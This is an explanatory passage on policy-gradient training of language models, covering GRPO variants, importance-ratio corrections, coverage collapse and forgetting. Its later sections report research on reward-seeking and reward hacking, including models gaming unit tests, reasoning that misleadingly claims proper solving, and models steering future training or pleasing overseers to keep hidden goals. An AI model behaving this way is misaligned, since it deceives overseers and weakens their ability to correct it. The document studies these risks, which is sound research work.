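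For large groups, dividing the gradient of a prompt's success rate p by √(p(1 − p)) gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p across prompts instead of the average share of correct answers. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1 to 2 per cent then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent.

Liu and colleagues proposed leaving out the division. Lambert warns that this reduces the weight of hard problems with only a few correct replies, which may provide a particularly valuable signal.

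*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), by Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues at Meta, partly supports this concern. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems, using many weightings. Emphasising hard problems made updates more informative but noisier. They found that this was more useful while a model was still exploring, and that emphasising medium difficulty was more useful later. For the smaller model, a weighting that adapted during training reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps sooner than the best fixed weighting. For the larger model, it did so 2,000 steps sooner. So difficulty bias isn't always harmful, even though it departs from the gradient of expected reward.

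When all the replies to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, with or without the division. *DAPO*, a variant of GRPO from the Chinese company ByteDance, removes such prompts from the batch. According to *APPO* (2026), DAPO was meant to solve instability and a loss of randomness in the policy during GRPO training on long reasoning.

### Length bias

GRPO also averages over the tokens in each reply, through the factor 1/|y_i|, whereas REINFORCE adds up the token scores. Liu and colleagues objected that this factor makes each token's update depend on the length of the reply.

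Suppose a batch contains two replies, one with 100 tokens and one with 900. The table shows each token's weight under GRPO and two alternatives, before multiplication by the advantage.

| Rule | Token in short reply | Token in long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each reply (GRPO) | 0.0050 | 0.00056 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch (DAPO) | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Divide by a fixed length, here 1,000 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

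If both replies are wrong and have the same advantage, GRPO discourages each token in the shorter one nine times as strongly, so training can teach the model to write longer wrong answers. If both are correct instead, GRPO encourages each token in the shorter one nine times as strongly. The effect on average length therefore depends on the mix of correct and incorrect replies.

DAPO's rule weights all tokens in a batch equally, but its divisor still depends on the lengths of the sampled replies. Dividing by a fixed length only rescales the REINFORCE sum.

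Liu and colleagues called their version without either division *Dr. GRPO*, for "GRPO done right". Its advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, which equals the leave-one-out advantage times (k − 1)/k, or 0.94 for k = 16. With one update per batch, the clip has no effect, so apart from any KL penalty, Dr. GRPO is leave-one-out REINFORCE with a slightly lower learning rate.

### Repairing the value network

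*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, argues for keeping a value network when replies are long. A method without one gives every token in a reply the same advantage, even if a single step caused the failure. An accurate value network could locate that step.

An accurate value network is hard to train. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that ByteDance's researchers trained with ordinary PPO scored only 5 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems for US secondary-school students. They traced the failure partly to the usual practice of starting the value network as a copy of the reward model. The value network has to predict the final reward from an unfinished reply, but a reward model learns to score finished replies and tends to give unfinished ones low scores.

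Setting λ = 0.95 makes this worse, because in a long reply the value network then learns mostly from its own inaccurate predictions.

The researchers made three changes to the training of the value network and the use of its predictions:

- Before reinforcement learning, they trained the value network on complete returns from a fixed policy.
- During reinforcement learning, they used λ = 1 to compute the value network's targets.
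- For the policy's advantages, they made λ depend on the length l of the reply: λ = 1 − 1/(αl), where α is a constant.

With a fixed λ of 0.95, temporal-difference errors matter mostly within about 1/(1 − λ) = 20 tokens. If α is 0.05, the new formula extends this range to 50 tokens in a 1,000-token reply and to 500 in a 10,000-token reply.

VAPO scored 60.4 per cent on AIME 2024, about 10 points more than DAPO with the same base model, and none of several training runs crashed. The result shows that a value network can work well for long reasoning, but the value network alone may not explain the lead over DAPO, because VAPO also adopted two of DAPO's changes and added a supervised loss on correct replies. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 10-point lead amounts to three problems.

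Ahmadian and colleagues used λ = 1 for the policy in *Back to Basics*, and ByteDance used it for the value network in VAPO. Each found λ = 0.95 unsuitable for that part of training.

### Why importance ratios matter again

Ahmadian and colleagues could ignore importance ratios because their policies stayed close to the ones that had generated the replies. Large systems for training reasoning models often don't meet this condition.

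A reasoning model may write from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer. If a program waits for the slowest answer in every batch, most of its processors sit idle. Many systems therefore generate answers on one set of processors while they update the policy on another, so the policy has changed by the time an answer is finished.

Some systems also make several updates per batch. Lambert reports that DAPO makes 16. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, a family of open models, were trained with four updates per batch, but the 405-billion-parameter version with only one, to keep training stable.

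The small differences between the generating and training programs' probabilities also add up over long replies. Suppose each token's log-probability has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 10,000 tokens, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. An error of 2 changes the whole reply's probability ratio by a factor of about 7.

The ratios are especially unstable in *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. PPO and GRPO clip each token's ratio, but this can remove useful signals. Suppose a reply of 100 tokens has an advantage of 1. One token, which begins an important step in the reasoning, has a ratio of 1.5, and the others have a ratio of 1. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes that token's gradient. The next three methods treat such a token differently.

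*Group sequence policy optimization* (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole reply:

ρ_i = (π_θ(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x))^(1/|y_i|).

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example it is 1.5^(1/100), or about 1.004, so all 100 tokens keep their gradients with almost equal weight. A single unusual token hardly affects the update. However, the reply's true importance ratio is 1.5, so the method deliberately under-corrects and its estimate is biased. If the mean leaves the clip range in the direction the advantage favours, the whole reply loses its gradient.

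*Clipped importance sampling policy optimization* (CISPO), from the MiniMax-M1 project, keeps a separate ratio for each token but clips it before using it as a weight. The gradient for a token is

clip(ρ_(i,t), 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A_i × ∇log π_θ(y_(i,t) | x, y_(i,1), …, y_(i,t−1)).

The program treats the clipped ratio as a constant, so the gradient comes only from the log-probability, as in REINFORCE. With both limits set to 0.2, the unusual token in the example has a weight of 1.2, compared with 1.5 for the unclipped ratio and 0 under PPO's clip. Every token contributes to the update, so a token whose probability has already risen a long way can keep rising within the same batch. Clipping also adds some bias but lowers variance.

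*Truncated importance sampling* mainly corrects for the difference between the generating and training programs. It multiplies each token's update by

min( π_train(y_t) / π_gen(y_t), C ),

where the two probabilities come from the two programs with the same parameters, and C is a fixed limit. Open Instruct, an open-source training library, uses C = 2. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.015 and the generating program gave it 0.01, the weight is 1.5. If the generating program gave it 0.003, the ratio is 5 and the weight is 2. There is no lower limit, because small weights don't cause large updates. A program can combine this correction with PPO's clip, which then handles only changes in the policy since the batch was generated. Most of the major open-source libraries have adopted it.

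GSPO and CISPO both came from organisations that train very large mixture-of-experts models. Lambert notes that researchers have studied them less in smaller experiments, where they may also be less useful.

### Reinforcement learning for language models in 2026

Decugis and colleagues describe a common method for training on code and mathematics. The program generates several replies to each problem, checks whether each is correct, and updates the policy with a weighted policy gradient. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook calls this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The check may compare a final answer with a known one or run unit tests on code. For example, a reply to "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise.

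Such checks can't measure whether an explanation is clear or a reply is considerate, so developers still evaluate these qualities with reward models trained on human preferences. Lambert writes that reasoning models still go through a large amount of RLHF. Developers can also add a reward model's score to the result of a check.

GRPO and its variants are the usual choice for verifiable rewards. Gong and colleagues report in 2026 that developers have widely adopted them for reasoning models and agents, but still choose the number of replies per prompt mostly by trial and error. They give a formula for this choice, based on the three-term error of the gradient estimate, which slightly refines a 2026 result by Zhou and colleagues. If a program can afford N replies in total, with k per prompt, the expected squared error is

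c_1 k/N + c_2/N + c_3/(N(k − 1)).

A larger k leaves room for fewer prompts, which increases the first term, but gives a more accurate baseline, which reduces the last one. The error is smallest at

k = 1 + √(c_3/c_1).

If c_3 is 49 times c_1, the best group size is eight replies per prompt. The ratio changes during training, so Gong and colleagues re-estimated it at intervals. Models trained with their adaptive group size consistently did better than models trained with fixed group sizes, though training took modestly longer.

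Many programs for training reasoning models also omit the KL penalty, so they don't need a reference model. GRPO needs no value network, and a verifiable reward replaces the reward model, so the policy is the only one of PPO-based RLHF's four networks that remains.

Much of this software still uses PPO's clip and importance ratios. Decugis and colleagues kept the clip in all their comparisons, and DAPO sets separate upper and lower limits so that the probability of rare tokens can rise further in one batch. But many programs run PPO or GRPO with only one update per batch. If the replies are fresh and the generation and training programs compute the same probabilities, the clip has no effect. In that case, PPO with a value network becomes an ordinary actor–critic method, and GRPO becomes REINFORCE with normalised rewards.

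Judging individual steps may become more important as models carry out longer tasks with tools. Shen and colleagues identify delayed feedback and assigning credit over time as problems in training such models. A value network is one possible solution. Another is to combine GRPO with *on-policy distillation*, in which a teacher model gives a training signal for the tokens in the student's own replies. This provides detailed feedback without a value network, but it requires a suitable teacher and depends on the quality of the student's replies.

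## What reward does to a model under policy-gradient training

REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all multiply the update that makes a sampled reply more or less probable by a factor based on reward. Researchers agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a model trained this way will come to pursue reward. The update reinforces only behaviour that the model samples, which affects the abilities it can gain and how much it forgets.

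### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued against the common expectation that a capable system trained by reinforcement learning will pursue its reward. Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In one example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. If the robot were a reward optimizer, it would rather press the button itself than put the trash away.

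Reward enters the policy-gradient update only as a number that multiplies the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action. Two reward functions that give the same numbers to the sampled actions therefore produce the same update, whatever their designers meant to measure. The policy network doesn't receive this number as an input, and a developer can delete the reward model after training without changing the probability of any reply.

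A policy can also earn every available reward without representing reward. A thermostat, for example, only has to learn to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. *Physics of RL* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which a model memorises a good action for every training situation.

Training on reward does not by itself guarantee a model that seeks reward. Turner goes further and predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward above other things. Whether he is right depends on which computations the updates build inside a network, which the policy-gradient formula does not determine.

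For example, suppose a single logistic unit decides whether a robot picks up an object. One input is 1 if the object is trash, another is 1 if the wall is blue, and a third is 1 if a person is standing at the reward button. When all three inputs are 1, each weight changes by the same amount, α r (y − p). With a learning rate α = 0.1, a reward r = 1 and a probability p = 0.5 of picking up the object, picking it up (y = 1) raises each weight by 0.05. The weight for trash, which the designer cares about, rises no more than the weight for the wall colour or for the person at the button that delivers the reward. The weights receive different updates only in episodes where the inputs differ from one another.

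Turner makes a similar argument. Few people expect a robot trained in a blue room to care about blue walls, so we also need a specific reason to expect it to care about reward.

Training can give the unit a nonzero weight on a feature that had no influence on the action, because a weight of zero is updated in the same way as any other. The essay originally stated that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but Turner withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients in November 2022.

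*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known case of a model learning the wrong feature. A game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. It learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

Turner gives two further reasons to doubt that reward becomes the goal. First, the robot's trash-related computations are reinforced before it understands the button. Once it understands, it can predict that pressing the button would change its goals and leave the trash where it is, so it has a reason not to press it. Second, selecting for reward need not produce reward optimizers, since evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without making fitness their goal. The example of evolution shows that selecting for something doesn't always make it the goal, but it doesn't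 show what happens in neural networks.

### The case that training favours reward-seeking

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the first RLHF papers, set out the main counterargument in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that if a model understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. The two policies would score equally only if the reward matched task completion perfectly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that a model trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will reward.

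A small calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a share p of a model's replies rely on reasoning about the grader, and a single logistic parameter θ sets p. If these replies earn Δ more reward on average than the others, the average update to θ is

α p(1 − p) Δ.

When both kinds of reply earn the same average reward, the average update is zero, so training doesn't tend to favour reward-seeking. If 1 per cent of the training tasks have a faulty check that only replies aimed at the grader exploit, the difference in average reward, Δ, is 0.01, and the average update favours those replies at every step.

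How fast p rises depends heavily on where it starts. With α = 1, p takes about 1,300 average updates to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Reaching 0.5 takes about 10,800 updates from 0.01 and about 101,000 from 0.001. So even if Christiano is right about the direction of training, a run may end long before reward-seeking becomes common.

A model might also influence its own training. In the same discussion, Steve Byrnes suggested that an agent that first comes to want task completion could later avoid experiences that would change this goal. Turner imagined an agent that was trained to collect raspberries and, to protect its goal, avoids a blueberry that would bring a much larger reward. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent that could predict the effects of its training could also predict the larger reward, and would go for the blueberry.

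Whether reward is the optimization target may depend on the algorithm. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer gwern argued that it is for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Systems that choose plans by predicting their future reward contain an estimate of reward by design. In September 2023, Turner added a note to his essay saying that it addresses model-free policy gradients, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

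PPO's critic also predicts reward, but PPO uses it only during training. If the critic and the policy share parameters, the policy's network can learn features that predict reward. Even then, the policy doesn't necessarily choose actions to increase the predicted reward.

*Physics of RL* models the dispute mathematically. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those where the model reasons about reward and those where it relies on task-specific skills, and assumes that either kind can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can come to dominate if it starts with a higher success rate or improves quickly enough to overtake task-specific skills. More varied environments favour it further if it has an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. Under those conditions, a model that rarely reasons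 about reward at the start needs more varied training before such reasoning dominates.

These results depend on several assumptions, including that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the attempts that do think about it. The post calls this simplification unrealistic. It proposes training small language models to test whether the predicted pattern occurs.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary intermediate reasoning, and argues that the same reasons make several related goals plausible. A model could therefore pursue something close to reward without being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

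Unlike Turner's robot, which starts with no concept of reward, a pretrained language model can already reason about rewards and graders, so training can reinforce such reasoning from the first update. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effect of pretraining. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

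### Evidence from language models

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies models that reason about how a task is graded or rewarded. OpenAI's account of the work reports that in some scenarios this reasoning was elaborate by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. It was often hard to tell whether a model thought it was being trained or tested.

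This reasoning can be wrong. A model may recognise a safety test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but conclude that the test rewards obedience.

Policy gradients can reinforce reasoning about the grader because it is part of the sampled reply. If a correct reply begins with a sentence about the grader and has an advantage of 0.5 under GRPO, each token in that sentence also receives an advantage of 0.5. Over many replies, the effect averages out if such sentences make no difference to success, but if they help, they are reinforced.

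A sentence about reward still doesn't prove that the model acted to get it. The model might be repeating a phrase from its pretraining data, or using "reward" to mean doing well. Højmark and colleagues therefore developed a test that doesn't rely on the model's explanation. They use synthetic documents to give models contrasting beliefs about what is rewarded, then compare their behaviour. A change in behaviour is evidence that the model acts on what it expects to be rewarded. MLST, a podcast that discussed the method with researchers from Apollo Research, notes that the results for OpenAI's o3 come from an intermediate checkpoint without safety training, so they may not apply to the released model.

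*Reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, can't settle the dispute either. A model that writes a program to output the expected answers to unit tests instead of solving the problem may want reward, or it may be repeating a trick that succeeded earlier in training.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what models learn from reward hacking in environments used for production training. They found that describing the same hack differently in the prompt changed how the model generalised from it. This is possible because the update contains ∇log π_θ(y | x), and the prompt is part of x. The same reply with the same reward can therefore change the parameters differently under two prompts. Experiments are needed to find out which broader behaviour each change produces.

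*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiments with open models and software. Reward hacking appeared consistently across a range of models and settings, but it led to severe misbehaviour on only some tests. With a KL penalty, a model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning misleadingly described solving the problem properly. There was more misbehaviour without the penalty. These results suggest that the broader effects of reward hacking depend on the model and the training setup.

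In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape later models. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also describes evidence that models sometimes take future checkpoints into account, in some cases calling them future versions of themselves. Byrnes and Turner had raised the possibility that an agent would consider the effects of its own training. These findings show that some models reason this way, but not that the reasoning usually controls their behaviour.

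A model with this kind of foresight might seek reward only as a means to another goal, pleasing its overseers now to achieve that goal later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that such a model could be harder to correct, because further training might change its beliefs about the overseers and leave the goal intact. The post suggests that current reward-seeking is probably not of this kind, and lists as an open problem whether reward-seeking models are harder to align.

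### Only sampled behaviour is reinforced

A policy-gradient update uses only the rewards of sampled replies. If a model never writes a certain reply during training, training is the same whether that reply's reward would have been 0 or 1,000. The reply's probability can still change, because all replies share the model's parameters and their probabilities must add up to 1.

The strategies a model tries early in training can determine which one it learns, as *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates. A strategy that is common at the start receives more updates, which make it more common, so it then receives still more. Two models trained with the same reward can therefore learn different strategies if they start with different tendencies.

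Training may also leave a behaviour unchanged if the rewarded replies rarely involve it. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B for racial bias by measuring how its probabilities for words describing a speaker changed when a message was in African American English instead of Standard American English. They then trained the model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using leave-one-out REINFORCE with four replies per prompt.

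These hidden associations barely changed, while associations with explicitly named racial groups shifted more. The hidden ones may have changed less because ordinary conversations gave them little chance to affect the reward. But DPO and a related method gave similar results with fixed pairs of replies, so on-policy sampling can't be the whole explanation.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

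If training reinforces only what a model already writes, it might make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers test this by measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose that before training, a model succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts at one problem and 2 per cent of its attempts at another. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to 0.1 per cent.

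| | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 45% | 55% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the original finds correct answers to more problems in 100 attempts. In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported a similar reversal in language models trained with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly concentrates abilities the original model already has.

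Nvidia's ProRL project reached a different conclusion the same year. After longer training on varied tasks, a small model solved problems that its starting model had failed on every attempt.

Policy-gradient training reinforces only replies that the model has already sampled, yet it can produce an ability that the original model could hardly ever show. A language model gives every reply a positive probability, so in a strict sense no reply is new to it. But suppose a solution needs five steps, and the model takes each one correctly with probability 0.1. The whole solution then appears about once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 0.5, the solution appears about once in 32.

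How much the policy narrows also depends on how the update weights successes and failures. Decugis and colleagues found that correct programs resemble one another more than incorrect ones do, so giving extra weight to successes quickly concentrated the policy on a few kinds of answer. Giving extra weight to failures kept the policy more random, and it learned quickly at first, but both the reward and pass@100 later fell because the updates had become almost entirely confined to a single direction in the output layer.

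Their adaptive weighting gave the best balance across values of k on programming problems and on mathematics problems not used in training. They also found that entropy did not predict pass@100, so a model that has become less random may still be able to find different solutions.

### Coverage collapse

Even an exact policy gradient can make the best reply less probable while expected reward rises. Suppose three replies earn 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each reply has its own logit, whose gradient is the reply's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward, 0.82. The gradients are 0.018, 0.064 and −0.082. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises expected reward from 0.820 to 0.831, but the probability of the best reply falls from 0.100 to 0.097.

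The second-best reply gains more because it is already common. In this example the best reply loses only a little probability, and it recovers once the worst one has almost disappeared.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved that the loss can be far larger. They measure a policy's *coverage* by

C = E[ 1 / π_θ(best replies | x) ],

where the average is over prompts. For a single prompt, C is the average number of attempts needed to get a best reply, so a smaller value is better.

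Their theorem concerns a one-prompt problem in which C starts at no more than 6. Each reply has its own parameter, and training uses exact gradients with a learning rate of at most 0.2. Before the policy can settle within ε of the maximum reward, C grows to about e^(c/√ε), where c is a constant. The number of updates is at least proportional to C/(α√ε). If c were 1, C would reach about 3,000 for ε = 1/64 and about 9 million for ε = 1/256.

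Williams warned that an unlucky series of samples can leave a learner on a worse action, but *coverage collapse* does not depend on bad luck, because it occurs even when the gradients are exact. Sampling would make learning harder still if only the best replies earned a reward, because most batches would contain none of those replies.

A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the highest reward, and a penalty that weak has little effect until coverage has become exponentially worse. Huang and colleagues instead propose replacing the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. The penalty can then be strong, because each stage only has to improve a little on the last. In their demonstration, replacing the reference model every 100 steps kept coverage improving and avoided the long plateau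 of plain REINFORCE.

They proved that versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets avoid the problem when the policy is a softmax over fixed pretrained features, but a full language model's features change during training. ProRL also used resets, which fits the theory, but it trained for longer and on more varied tasks too, so its results can't isolate the effect of the resets. The theorem shows that coverage collapse can happen, and Huang and colleagues expect it in more complex settings, but experiments are needed to determine how often it limits real language models.

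### Forgetting under on-policy training

Sampling from the current policy may also help a model keep its earlier abilities. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual style 30 per cent of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar style 2 per cent of the time, and incorrectly the other 68 per cent of the time. Both kinds of correct answer earn a reward of 1.

Among policies that always answer correctly, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original keeps the two styles in their original proportions, and its divergence is −log 0.32, or 1.14. Training with an exact policy gradient and a separate parameter for each kind of answer shifts the proportions somewhat towards the usual style, and the divergence approaches a value between 1.14 and 1.20. Supervised fine-tuning on answers in the unfamiliar style would also make every answer correct, but the divergence would approach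 −log 0.02, or 3.91.

The difference comes from the data rather than the use of reward. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers would keep the original proportions and approach a divergence of 1.14.

This calculation covers only the new task. It doesn't show that a model with a smaller divergence on that task will also retain more of its ability on other tasks, since all tasks share the same parameters. The 2025 paper *RL's Razor* compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in experiments where both reached similar performance on a new task. It found that reinforcement learning tended to preserve more of the model's earlier abilities, and that the amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task.

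On-policy training can still cause forgetting, as it did in InstructGPT despite the KL penalty.
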